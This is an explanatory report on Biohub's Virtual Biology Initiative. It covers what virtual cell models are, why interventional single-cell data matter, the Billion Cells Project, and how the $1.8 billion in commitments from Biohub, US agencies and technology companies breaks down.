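# Biohub's Virtual Biology Initiative: its data, its release terms and the models it is meant to train

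## What is the Virtual Biology Initiative, and what is a virtual cell?

The Virtual Biology Initiative is a five-year programme to generate open biological data for training AI models that predict how living cells behave. Biohub, a nonprofit biomedical research institute in California, leads it. Biohub (2026) announced the programme on April 29, 2026 and committed $500 million of its own money. US government agencies and technology companies joined on October 7, and the partners now put their combined commitments at $1.8 billion. The programme covers experiments on cells, new instruments for measuring them, and putting the results into a common form. Biohub has promised to make the data it generates open and freely available to scientists everywhere.

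Most of those data do not exist yet. In October Alex Rives, the Biohub head of science responsible for meeting the schedule, expected a first dataset in about a year and accurate predictive models within five years, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*.

The Virtual Biology Initiative pays for measurements that could be used to train better biological models. It is not itself software, but it is easy to confuse with Biohub's software platforms, where biologists can run models that have already been trained. Researchers can use Biohub's protein models on its servers through biohub.ai, as KSL reported in May 2026, and its "virtual cells platform" offers models of cells free of charge.

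### Biohub

Priscilla Chan, a paediatrician, and her husband Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, started Biohub in 2016. For most of its history it was part of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the couple's wider philanthropy, which also gave to education and local causes. In November 2025 they gathered their biomedical research under the Biohub name. *An update from our founders* describes Biohub as their "primary philanthropic effort" from then on. The legal entity is Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, Inc., a 501(c)(3) organisation (the US tax category for charities), and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative supports it with strategy, funding and operations, according to Biohub's *Join us in our mission*. It has research centres in San Francisco, New York and Chicago.

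Meta is a separate company from Biohub and has been one of the initiative's funders since October 2026. Chan and Zuckerberg have pledged to give away 99% of their Meta shares over their lifetimes, primarily through Biohub, so Meta's stock price also affects how much Biohub can eventually spend.

Rives also worked at Meta before joining Biohub. A computer scientist with posts at MIT and the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, he started the Evolutionary Scale Modeling project at Meta's AI research lab, according to Biohub's *Alex Rives*. The project applied language-modelling methods to proteins, treating a protein's chain of amino acids much like a sentence. He then co-founded a company, EvolutionaryScale, to continue the work. Biohub took on the company's team and made him head of science (Biohub, 2025).

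His background helps to explain why Biohub is spending so much on data. Protein models could learn from sequences that evolution had produced and biologists had spent decades collecting. Nobody has a comparable body of data on how cells respond to change. Rives told Reuters that the models need to capture "the language of the cell", and that this "doesn't exist today".

### What a cell's state is, and how biologists record it

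A human body has an estimated 37 trillion cells, and nearly all of them carry the same DNA. A neuron differs from a liver cell because each uses different parts of that DNA. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for a protein. To use a gene, the cell makes a short-lived copy of it in RNA, then reads that copy to build the protein. Proteins do most of the cell's work. They speed up chemical reactions, carry signals, and switch other genes on and off.

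A cell's state is its condition at a given moment. *Beyond Representation* (Bunne and Regev, 2026) includes in it the RNA and proteins present, the chemical marks on the DNA, the cell's shape, its place in the tissue and its interactions with neighbouring cells. No instrument records all of this at once. RNA is the part that biologists can record cheaply for millions of cells.

The method is single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA molecules of thousands of genes in each cell. Before it, laboratories ground up a piece of tissue and measured the average across its cells, which Bunne and Regev call a molecular "smoothie". An average can hide the cells that matter most, such as the one tumour cell in a hundred that resists a drug.

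A perturbation is a deliberate change to a cell, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. The table below shows invented RNA counts for three genes in two cells, before and after a drug that shuts down gene A.

| RNA molecules | Cell 1, before | Cell 1, after | Cell 2, before | Cell 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 40 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Gene B | 20 | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| Gene C | 8 | 30 | 8 | 9 |

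Each column is a very small description of a cell's state, and the difference between a cell's two columns is the cell's response to the drug. The value for gene A falls in both cells, as expected. The value for gene C nearly quadruples in cell 1 but barely changes in cell 2, so the drug affected the two cells differently.

No laboratory could fill in this table as it stands. Sequencing a cell's RNA destroys the cell (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026, *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*), so nobody can measure the same cell before and after treatment. Researchers instead treat one group of cells, leave a similar group alone, and compare the two. The counts are also incomplete, because the common version of the method, which isolates cells in droplets, captures only 5 to 20 percent of each cell's RNA molecules. If it has a 10 percent chance of capturing each molecule, it will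 miss all eight RNA copies of gene C in an untreated cell about 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸) and record a zero for an active gene.

Even a perfect count of a cell's RNA would be incomplete, because RNA indicates only which proteins the cell is preparing to make, and proteins carry out the cell's functions. In a roadmap from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, *A path towards AI-scale, interoperable biological data*, Aevermann, Califano and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that no single type of measurement will be enough to model a cell.

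### Observing cells and intervening in them

Most of the largest collections of cell data are observational, meaning that they record cells as they are. The best-known example is the Human Cell Atlas, an international effort that began in 2016 to map every type of human cell. By 2025 it had nearly finished first versions for eighteen organs and systems. Interventional data record how cells respond to a deliberate change. The initiative aims to collect both kinds, but its October announcement emphasizes interventional data. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) promises records of cell responses across "far more cell types and conditions" than anyone has studied.

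The reason is how AI developers train these models. A foundation model is a large model that its developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Bunne and Regev describe one common way to train such a model on cells, which is to hide some of the values in a cell's profile and have the model fill them in from the rest. This requires a great many profiles but no labels or experiments.

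In the "before" columns of the table, gene B's value is half of gene A's in both cells. If the same held in a million other untreated cells, a model trained on them would learn this rule and fill in hidden values of gene B almost perfectly. But when a drug lowers gene A to 2 in cell 1, the rule gives 1 for gene B, while the true value is 21.

The rule was a correct description of untreated cells. It just did not contain the reason for the pattern, and at least three arrangements would have produced it:

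- gene A's protein switches on gene B;
- gene B's protein switches on gene A;
- some third protein switches on both.

More untreated cells of the same kind will not show which arrangement is right. The "after" columns rule out the first, because gene B held steady when gene A fell, and a second experiment that silenced gene B would help distinguish the other two. Statisticians write P(B | A = 2) for the distribution of B among cells that happen to have an A of 2, and P(B | do(A = 2)) for its distribution when somebody forces A to 2. A drug developer wants the second distribution, but observational data directly provide only the first.

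A model trained only on untreated cells also has to extrapolate, because none of those cells resembles the treated version of cell 1, with hardly any gene A and plenty of gene B. Interventional data have a milder form of the same problem. Testing the drug only on cell 2 would give no hint that gene C would rise sharply in cell 1, which is a good reason to test many kinds of cell as well as many drugs.

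Observational data are still useful because they show which genes tend to move together and what kinds of cell exist, which gives a model a starting point. Bunne and Regev report that models trained on large collections of undisturbed cells, and then adapted to predict responses, have extended to new perturbations "with partial success". Stańczak and Niazi are more critical, noting that in recent comparisons several such models failed to beat very simple guesses, including the guess that nothing changes. The two kinds of data are also less distinct than the table suggests. People are born with genetic differences, which Aevermann and colleagues treat as natural perturbations, and they plan to profile cells from 10,000 human donors.

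### From equations to learned models

A virtual cell is a computer model meant to predict a cell's state and how it changes after an intervention. *VCWorld* (2025) traces the phrase to 2001, when Loew and Schaff described a tool that biologists could use to simulate chemical reactions, diffusion and the movement of molecules across membranes.

In models of that older kind a scientist writes down the rules. For the RNA of gene A the simplest rule is a differential equation:

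dm/dt = k − d·m

Here m is the number of RNA molecules in the cell, k is the number the cell makes per hour, and d is the fraction that decays per hour. The count settles at m = k/d, where production and decay balance. If the cell makes 4 molecules an hour and a tenth of its molecules decay each hour, the count settles at 40, the figure for cell 1 in the table. A drug that cuts production to 0.2 an hour brings the count down to 2.

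With an equation like this, the modeller can predict a drug's effect without ever seeing a treated cell, as long as the equation is right and the drug acts on k. But somebody has to know the form of the equation, both rates and where the drug acts, and the same for every other gene and all the links between them. Researchers managed this for a whole organism in 2012, in a model that *PRAXIS-VirtualCell* (2026) credits to Karr and colleagues. The organism was *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with one of the smallest genomes known, 482 genes by the count that later AI researchers cite. A human cell has some 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and nobody has the equations for them.

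The models that the initiative has in view are of a different kind. A learned model is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters:

predicted state = f(starting state, perturbation)

Training adjusts the function's parameters until its predictions come close to the laboratory measurements in many examples. Nobody has to write down a rate of decay, but the data must then supply whatever the equations would have, including the difference between cause and coincidence. An equation-based model can answer a question about a new drug if its rules are correct. The main reason for a data programme on this scale is that a learned model generally needs data on enough interventions to learn what interventions do.

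Bunne, Roohani and colleagues (2024) gave the fullest early account of the idea in *How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence*, which later appeared in the journal *Cell*. They said the older simulations had stalled for three reasons: cells work on many scales at once, from atoms to tissues; their processes involve huge numbers of interacting parts; and small changes in input can produce large changes in output. They proposed a large neural network that would learn from data instead. They wanted it to represent cell states in one common form, across species and types of measurement, and to predict how cells behave and change, including under perturbations that no laboratory has tried. It should also let scientists run experiments on the computer, with an estimate of its own confidence, so that they know which real experiments to do next.

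The paper is a manifesto and reports no working model. It grew partly out of a workshop hosted by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, where several of its authors worked, so it is better read as the thinking behind Biohub's programme than as independent support for it. Bunne and colleagues accept that biologists may have to give up fully mechanistic models for ones that predict well, and they suggest that building trust in a virtual cell may matter more than how to build one.

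Proposals since then have mostly grown larger. In August 2026 Eric Xing, one of the 2024 authors and a co-founder of GenBio AI, and colleagues proposed a "digital organism" that would link models of DNA, proteins, cells, tissues and health outcomes in one simulator. In Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026), he called Biohub a "friendly competitor" that leans more on language-model methods. Within days GenBio announced AIDO Cell, which it described as the first system to simulate a human cell from DNA up to whole-cell behaviour. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, welcomed it in *GenBio Launches a "Virtual Cell" AI Model* but said nobody had yet solved cell biology. In September the Zitnik Lab at Harvard published a paper in *Cell* on "biomedical world models", AI systems that simulate how biological systems change under interventions.

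Stańczak and Niazi complain that "virtual cell" now covers anything from a chemical simulator to a digital twin of a patient. They propose a narrower, testable definition: a model that estimates a measurable response to a specified genetic or chemical intervention in a defined kind of cell, and that others can score against results its developers held back. The initiative's partners want much more. Nicole Kleinstreuer, a deputy director of the US National Institutes of Health, spoke in October of "universal cell models" able to predict how *any* cell responds. No such model exists, and Bunne and Regev, who both helped write the 2024 paper, describe today's foundation models as first steps toward virtual cells.

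## What did Biohub launch in April 2026, and what did it build on?

Biohub committed $500 million over five years, with $400 million for its own technology and data and $100 million for research elsewhere. It already had nearly a decade of experience with cell data, mostly from its time inside the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Its unfinished plan to measure a billion cells became part of the new programme.

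### A decade of cell atlases

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative was an early supporter of the Human Cell Atlas. In 2017 it funded 38 pilot projects for the atlas and offered money and engineers for a shared data platform, according to Biohub's *Announcing 85 grants to support the Human Cell Atlas*. In April 2018 it awarded the 85 grants to 83 lead scientists at 53 institutions in nine countries (Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, 2018). In June 2019 it added $68 million for teams that each had at least three lead scientists and at least one computational biologist or software engineer. An international federation of researchers, which now has more than 3,900 members, continued to run the atlas.

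Biohub also led an atlas of its own, Tabula Sapiens, which covers cells from many human organs. Its best-known resource is probably CELLxGENE (read "cell by gene"), a free online collection of single-cell data from laboratories around the world. In 2020 CELLxGENE was still a program for viewing such data, according to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *cellxgene* (2020). By May 2023 its downloadable collection held about 37 million unique human and mouse cells from 562 datasets, according to CZ CELLxGENE Discover's *Census data releases* (2023). A later paper, *CZ CELLxGENE Discover*, reports a total of more than 93 million.

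The December 2023 release had 63 million records of human cells but only 36 million unique human cells, because many cells appear in more than one dataset. Headline totals for cell collections can therefore overstate how many cells have been measured.

The same release sorted cells by tissue, cell type, disease, sex and stage of development, among other things, but not by what an experimenter had done to them. That is unsurprising for a collection of mostly observational data, but it shows how little CELLxGENE then offered for training a model on interventions.

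### The Billion Cells Project

In February 2025 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative announced the Billion Cells Project, which put more emphasis on interventions. The project would produce data on one billion single cells for training AI models, in a more consistent form than earlier collections. The initiative's *CZI launches Billion Cells Project with 10x Genomics, Ultima Genomics* gives mapping genetic perturbations across many cell types and tissues as an example of what biologists needed. The first datasets were to come from mice, zebrafish and primary human cells, which are taken from people rather than from lines that laboratories have grown for years.

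10x Genomics' technology for analysing individual cells and Ultima Genomics' high-volume sequencing machines made the project's scale affordable. In April 2025, Scale Bio, another single-cell company, joined the project, and Psomagen, a service laboratory, began work for the participating researchers. A year later the project had 17 coordinated parts, at institutions including MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and the Genome Institute of Singapore.

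In *Launching a Draft Version of the First Installment*, Alex Marson described work by his team at Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, as the project's first instalment. The team worked with CD4+ T cells, a type of immune cell, from four blood donors. Zhu, Dann and colleagues (2025) switched off 12,748 genes one at a time, covering every gene the cells were using, and reported the results in a draft paper, *Genome-scale perturb-seq in primary human CD4+ T cells maps context-specific regulators*. The journal *Cell* published the final version on August 28, 2026.

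The team screened 33.4 million cells and kept 22 million that were of good enough quality, according to Gladstone Institutes, which called this the largest contribution to the project so far. Those 22 million cells are 2.2 percent of a billion. Even if each of the 17 parts had delivered as many, the total would be 374 million. If other laboratories also lose a third of their cells, they will have to process about 1.5 billion to end up with a billion.

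The team behind the T cell data released its draft four months before the Virtual Biology Initiative began, so the data are better evidence of what Biohub's earlier funding could produce than of what the new $500 million will. Gladstone describes the Billion Cells Project as part of the initiative, though, so the data also count as an early result of it.

### The reorganisation of November 2025

The Chan Zuckerberg research teams merged under the Biohub name on November 6, 2025, which changed who made decisions about data. Rives joined with the EvolutionaryScale team and took charge of a single research strategy for laboratory experiments, data and AI. Biohub also planned to expand its computing tenfold by 2028, to 10,000 GPUs (the processors used to train most AI models).

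Biohub set four long-term goals: to build a unified AI model of the cell, improve imaging, develop instruments that follow inflammation as it happens, and reprogram immune cells to detect or treat disease. It also started the Virtual Immune System, a project to model human immunity.

In a companion statement, *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology*, Biohub argued that understanding how cells cause disease would require new technology for measuring many properties of cells at scale, as well as computation. Biohub had made the case for the April programme but had not yet given it a separate budget.

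### The launch on April 29, 2026

The $400 million for Biohub's own work covers three kinds of technology. The first is cryo-electron tomography, which makes three-dimensional images of frozen cells and can show molecules in place. The second is microscopy that can follow millions to billions of cells in living tissue. The third is tools for engineering molecules, cells and tissues, so that researchers can run better experiments and measure more in each one.

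The $400 million also has to pay for the data Biohub generates in its own laboratories. Biohub did not say how much would go to instruments and how much to measurements. The split affects the schedule, since a new microscope may need years of development before it produces data useful for training a model.

The $100 million for outside research is meant to start a field-wide data-generation effort and advance experimental methods. Spread evenly, it comes to $20 million a year, a modest sum next to the $68 million the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative gave in a single round for the Human Cell Atlas in 2019. Latent Space's *Biohub for Non-Biologists* puts Biohub's budget at about $1 billion a year, so the whole April commitment, at $100 million a year, would be roughly a tenth of it.

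Biohub called its commitment "only the start" and invited other funders and scientific partners to join. Rives said he hoped others would add to the $100 million, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology*. The first large response came in October, when the US agencies and technology companies joined.

Biohub named four research institutes and two consortia as partners:

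- the Allen Institute in Seattle, which promised datasets, biological models and research tools;
- the Arc Institute in California, which has a virtual cell programme of its own;
- the Broad Institute, whose scientists helped develop single-cell RNA sequencing and several ways of running perturbation screens;
- the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre;
- the Human Cell Atlas, which plans to extend its maps into three dimensions;
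- the Human Protein Atlas, a Swedish-based programme that has mapped human proteins since 2003 and now wants to study perturbations too.

These commitments were loose. Biohub said the partners had "plans to partner" and would work through both coordinated and independent efforts, but it gave no sums for them and no deadlines for delivering data. In October, Biohub added Gladstone Institutes to its list of participating institutions and left out Arc, although it did not present the list as complete.

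NVIDIA, the chipmaker, agreed to provide computing infrastructure, specialised software and technical expertise so that Biohub and its collaborators could process large datasets and train models on them. Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *CZI and NVIDIA accelerate virtual cell model development for scientific discovery* (2025) had already announced the two organisations' plans to process data on billions of cells. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs funds for donors to science, joined to help raise more money for data generation.

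### The comparison with the Human Genome Project

Biohub compared its plan with the Human Genome Project and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures. It said that the genome project succeeded because leading laboratories "aligned around a shared goal", and that the archive became important because researchers everywhere organised it and contributed to it. Biohub needs similar cooperation because it cannot pay for or carry out all the measurements itself. Two of its partners, the Broad and Sanger institutes, worked on the genome project.

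Allon Klein, a Harvard biologist who had just received one of the 85 grants, made this comparison in 2018. He said that the Human Cell Atlas might have an impact "perhaps on par with the genome project", according to Harvard Medical School's *Within Reach*.

The genome project is a reasonable precedent for how laboratories can share work, but a poor guide to how much work there is. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of DNA letters, so laboratories could divide it up, see what was missing and know when they were close to finished. A catalogue of cell responses has no fixed size, because there is always another drug, dose, combination or type of cell to try.

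The T cell data show how fast the numbers grow. Marson's team ended up with an average of about 1,700 usable cells for each gene it switched off. Suppose it now wanted to switch off genes two at a time, since genes often act together. The number of possible pairs is

12,748 × 12,747 / 2 ≈ 81 million.

At 1,700 cells per pair, the experiment would need about 140 billion cells, or 140 times the Billion Cells Project's target. That figure covers only one cell type and no drugs.

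Researchers also can't assume that a result from one setting will hold in another. Marson's team found that groups of genes work together very differently in resting T cells than in T cells fighting an infection. In the Gladstone Institutes announcement, he warned that models trained on data from a single setting will make poor predictions about real cells. The 1,700 cells per gene were already split among four donors, at rest and at several times after stimulation, leaving an average of fewer than 150 cells for each gene in each donor and condition.

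Biohub can reasonably reply that nobody intends to measure every combination, because a virtual cell is meant to predict the experiments that no one has done. But then the goal is a level of accuracy in the model, and no one knows how much data that will take, as Rives acknowledged at the launch. Funders can count cells, but they will have to test the models to find out whether there are enough, whereas funders of the genome project could ask what share of the genome was finished.

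The Protein Data Bank is the closer precedent. It has no end point either, and Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its model for predicting protein structures, on the archive even though it was incomplete. But a protein's structure usually varies much less between settings than a cell's response does. The archive also took far longer than five years to build. Rives told Axios that the advances in protein biology "came through decades of investment".

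### Grants and projects since the launch

Biohub does not appear to have announced any grants from the initiative's $100 million. On November 9, 2026, none of the twelve latest items on its news page was about one. It has announced other awards since April, some for closely related research.

In May Biohub named 15 teams that will try to measure molecules in living tissue. Most current methods require researchers to freeze or destroy the tissue first, so they capture only one moment. Biohub's *Biology’s blind spot* describes several alternatives, including T cells engineered to report their own molecular activity and tiny needles that sample live tissue. The same month, *The immune cell engineers* presented 15 separate Biohub projects to reprogram immune cells. In one, David Baker's group is designing protein circuits that let a cell respond to combinations of signals.

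Both sets of projects resemble the measurement and engineering work that Biohub wants to fund through the initiative. But applications for the live-tissue grants, under Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Advancing Technologies for Spatiotemporal Omics in Live Tissue* (2025), and for the immune-cell grants closed on November 13, 2025, so Biohub had planned both rounds before the initiative existed. It did not credit the initiative when it announced the winners.

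A software fund opened five days after the launch. Biohub and Wellcome, a British health foundation, together provided $20 million in anchor funding, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026). The fund offers up to $250,000 for life science software tools and up to $1 million for widely used code libraries and similar shared projects. Such software could help researchers use the initiative's data, but Renaissance Philanthropy presented the fund as a separate venture.

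The call for proposals that best matches the April plans concerns cryo-electron tomography. Researchers must freeze a cell so quickly that its water turns to a glass-like solid, because ice crystals would disrupt the cell's structure. They usually discover this damage only under the electron microscope, after a long preparation. In *Accelerating Cryo-ET Through Improved Vitrification and Monitoring* (2026), Biohub offered up to $500,000 over two years for better freezing methods and up to $250,000 for ways to check the ice earlier.

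Applications were open from June 4 to July 16, 2026. Companies and universities from any country could apply, subject to US sanctions law, but employees of Meta, Biohub and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative could not. Biohub did not link this call to the initiative by name either, and it did not promise a set number of awards. Ten grants of the largest size would total $5 million. Biohub expected to notify applicants in late October at the earliest and expected projects to begin on December 1.

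## Who is providing the $1.8 billion, and how much of it is new money?

On October 7, 2026, Biohub announced that the US Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and three companies had joined the initiative, and put the partners' combined contribution at $1.8 billion. About $800 million of that was a new commitment. Biohub had already pledged $500 million in April, and the US government had already spent the remaining $500 million on datasets that NIH will now contribute.

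| Partner | Stated amount | What it covers | New in October? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million over five years | Its own technology and data, and research elsewhere | No, pledged in April |
| Department of Energy | More than $500 million over five years | Laboratory measurement, imaging, modelling and computing | Yes, but Biohub named no budget for it |
| NIH | More than $500 million, already spent | Existing datasets, repositories and knowledge bases | No |
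| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million together | New technologies and datasets | Yes |

The rounded amounts account for the whole total:

$500 million + $500 million + $500 million + $300 million = $1.8 billion

Subtracting NIH's past spending leaves $1.3 billion for work from April 2026 onwards. Subtracting Biohub's April pledge as well leaves the $800 million. Both federal figures are minimums, so the true sums could be somewhat higher.

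Biohub accurately described the partners as "investing $1.8 billion in funding, data, computation, and new measurement technology", but a reader could easily mistake the total for a budget. Biohub's headline rounded it up to "nearly $2 billion". Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*, reported that Biohub and the two agencies were "putting $1.8bn into data". The government has already spent more than a quarter of the total, so that share cannot pay for new measurements. China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) was more careful in *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸* (2026), describing a pool of money, data, computing power and measurement resources worth about $1.8 billion.

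### Cash, computing time and existing data

Biohub broke the total down by partner but did not say how much of it is cash. The $100 million it set aside in April for research outside Biohub is the clearest case of money that other scientists can spend.

The Department of Energy's contribution is harder to classify as new or existing money. It covers what Biohub calls "fundamental cell research", much of which will rely on equipment the department already runs, including exascale supercomputers (machines that can do a billion billion calculations a second) and sources of X-rays and neutrons. The department could pay a laboratory for new experiments or give researchers free time on a machine it would have run anyway, but only the new experiments would need extra money. Biohub did not say how the department had valued its contribution.

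Accounts also differ somewhat on what the department's money is for. According to EcoPortal's *El DOE articula esfuerzos con laboratorios nacionales para producir modelos predictivos* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the money will pay for computing infrastructure. Biohub and Reuters both listed laboratory measurement first and computing last. Biohub's account is probably the better guide because Biohub is a party to the agreement. If most of the $500 million went to computers, it would produce far less new data about cells.

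Biohub gave a single figure for the three companies and did not say how much each would provide, over how many years, or whether they would pay in cash. Companies sometimes count other kinds of help in totals like this. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from its partners in a different programme, including computing credits, access to AI models and scientific expertise as well as direct funding. (This sum is unrelated to the $800 million calculated above.) Google and Meta own a great deal of computing equipment and could contribute in the same way, though neither Biohub nor Reuters reported that they would.

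NVIDIA's promised computing infrastructure, software and expertise appear to be in addition to the $1.8 billion. Biohub put no price on them, and the amounts in the table add up to that total without them.

### The Genesis Mission

The department's share comes through the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for using AI in science. President Trump started it by executive order in November 2025 with the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Its main technical project, the American Science and Security Platform, is meant to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific datasets, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

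The programme began at the Department of Energy. In July 2026 the White House said that more than 15 federal agencies would take part and announced over $5 billion in federal commitments (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The department chose 278 research projects that month. By October 9 it had 297 (Department of Energy, *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science*, 2026).

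The $500 million for cell research may be part of that $5 billion. If so, the October announcement specified where some of the money would go but did not add to it. The White House did not mention Biohub in July, though it promised further announcements about industry and philanthropy. Until the government publishes a fuller account, adding the two figures together risks counting the $500 million twice.

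The Genesis Mission is organised around national challenges, and the White House listed 18 of them in July. "Predicting Living Systems" is the one closest to Biohub's plans. Its stated purpose is to make biology "as predictable as the physical sciences". The departments of Energy, Agriculture, War, and Health and Human Services (which includes NIH) and the National Science Foundation are to combine their biological datasets with AI models and automated laboratories, so that researchers can connect genes and proteins to the behaviour of whole organisms.

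That goal is broader than a virtual cell because it includes agriculture and energy as well as health. NIH (2026) said only that its work with Biohub "aligns with" the challenge, not that the challenge will fund it.

### NIH's contribution

NIH leads the Bio Genesis Mission, a health branch of the programme. In July, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said its broad aims were to find the root causes of disease and speed up the development of treatments. NIH has a narrower task in the work with Biohub, which is to bring together existing datasets, data infrastructure and research programmes.

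NIH promised no new money in its own statement. It pointed to the national repositories that its National Library of Medicine catalogues, and to research programmes that are already building biological atlases and shared data standards. Biohub will help put the data into a consistent form for training models. NIH said this would apply to "appropriate" datasets, so it does not expect to include everything, and it did not say who would pay for it.

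The $500 million figure is what these data cost to produce, which is a poor measure of how useful they are for training a model. An expensive atlas of undisturbed cells may contain very little about how those cells respond to a drug. But a laboratory that can reuse good data doesn't have to pay for the same experiment again. NIH's contribution could therefore be worth much more or much less to the initiative than the government paid for it, and it will be hard to tell which until Biohub and NIH have chosen the datasets.

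NIH writes "super intelligence", or "SI", where Biohub writes "AI", and several sentences in their two announcements are otherwise almost identical. "SI-ready data" means AI-ready data. The Department of Energy also used the new term in October, although both the department and the White House were still using "AI" in July.

### Is the Department of Energy's share newly appropriated?

Biohub did not identify an appropriation (money approved by Congress) for the department's $500 million. Congress generally funds the department one year at a time, so a five-year promise depends on budgets Congress has not yet passed.

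The Department of Energy's most relevant budget is for its Biological and Environmental Research programme. It supports the Joint Genome Institute and the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory, both of which Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, named as resources for the partnership. The administration asked Congress to cut the programme by more than half for the 2027 fiscal year, which began six days before the October announcement. The figures below come from the department's *Biological and Environmental Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

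| Millions of dollars | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | 854.0 | 396.0 |
| Biological systems science | 405.0 | 271.5 |
| Biomolecular characterisation and imaging (included in biological systems science) | 47.0 | 33.5 |
| Biological facilities and infrastructure (included in biological systems science) | 97.6 | 101.9 |

About three quarters of the proposed cut would fall on earth and environmental science, which has little to do with virtual cells, but biological systems science would still lose a third of its funding. The department's commitment to the initiative, if spread evenly, comes to $100 million a year, or 37 percent of what the administration requested for all biological systems science.

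The plans in the request also do not fit well with what the department has promised Biohub. The programme concentrates on non-medical research on microbes, plants and ecosystems. It planned to reduce its work in structural biology and shift from conventional imaging towards methods that use quantum science. Yet Gil offered the partnership "advanced structural beamlines", which are X-ray instruments for working out the shapes of molecules, and Biohub expects to use the department's electron microscopy.

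The money could still appear. The administration drew up the request before the partnership, and Congress can approve a different amount. Other offices in the department run the supercomputers and the large X-ray and neutron sources, and they could supply part of the total. The department has also funded AI from outside its regular budget before. It paid for earlier projects partly with money from the tax law that the administration calls the Working Families Tax Cut, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*.

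The $500 million could also include work the department was already planning. Its budget request described a network of AI-ready biological data, linked to automated laboratories and to foundation models of proteins, microbes and plants. The biology programme was also supporting Genesis Mission projects that the department selected in July, as listed in the DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of that work might suit the initiative very well, but if it makes up much of the $500 million, the initiative will gain less new research than the figure suggests.

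For now, the department's share is best described as a new promise from an unidentified budget. EcoPortal reported that the department had confirmed signing a memorandum of understanding with NIH and Biohub on October 7. Agencies normally use such memoranda to record what each side intends to do, and seldom to transfer money, but EcoPortal described this one as committing the department to more than $500 million. In the statement that EcoPortal translated into Spanish, the department said that combining its laboratories with philanthropic and scientific leadership would set a new standard for open science and strengthen American leadership in the field, but it said little about where the money would come from.

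### Why the companies joined

Isomorphic Labs uses AI to design drugs and, like Google DeepMind, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said that predicting how biological systems behave would take more data than "any single organization can produce today". He expects the initiative's data to bring the industry closer to its next breakthrough. He also called Isomorphic a "founding member", although Biohub had launched the initiative more than five months earlier.

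Google DeepMind gave a similar reason. In a statement that EcoPortal published in Spanish, it said that solving the problem would require open experimental data on an unprecedented scale, showing how living cells behave and respond to change. The company had already benefited from a shared data collection when it built AlphaFold.

Both companies also have a commercial reason to pay, because funders from industry will be able to use the data they support before the public can. Rives explained this early access to Axios by saying that companies needed "some incentive" to take part, in remarks that Constantin quoted.

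Meta's reasons are less clear. Reuters quoted nobody from the company in its story about the announcement. Meta presumably gets the same early access as the other commercial funders, but it does not develop drugs. It also has much closer ties to Biohub than they do. Zuckerberg runs Meta and co-founded Biohub, and Rives used to work at Meta's research laboratory.

Biohub sometimes treats Meta as a related organisation. For example, it barred Meta's employees from applying for its June grants. Meta's decision to join is weaker evidence of outside confidence in the plan than Google DeepMind's, because Meta shares a founder with Biohub, while Alphabet has no such tie and competes with Meta in AI. The amount of new money from companies without that tie depends on how the $300 million was divided. If the three companies contributed equally, $200 million came from Alphabet's two companies and $100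 million from Meta.

Rives told Reuters that Biohub would next approach pharmaceutical companies and philanthropies for more funding, according to KSL. Drug companies' willingness to contribute would be a useful test of the initiative's commercial value, since they already pay for experiments that a good virtual cell might replace.

### Changes among the research partners

The Arc Institute is the only one of April's six research partners missing from the October list, and Gladstone Institutes is the only new name. Biohub gave no reason for either change.

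Gladstone's arrival is unsurprising, given its T cell work for the Billion Cells Project. Arc's absence from the October list is harder to interpret. Arc already had its own virtual cell programme in April, so the programme does not explain the change. The list may also be incomplete, so Arc may still be taking part.

Biohub's description of these relationships became slightly firmer. In April it said the institutions had "plans to partner". In October it said they were "committed to working together", while also pursuing independent efforts. Biohub said they would help scientists in universities and industry agree on research strategies, but it gave no dollar amounts for them. They may spend a good deal of their own money on related work, but the breakdown of the $1.8 billion includes none of it.

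Google and NVIDIA were already among 24 organisations that had agreed to work with the government on the Genesis Mission, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. Meta and Biohub were not on that list, so the October partnership gave them a new link to the programme and extended Google's existing one.

### The OpenAI Foundation's programme

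The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, committed more than $125 million to public biomedical data for AI research in September 2026, a few weeks before Biohub's announcement. Reuters described the programme as grants for biological and medical datasets, which could cover more than measurements of cells.

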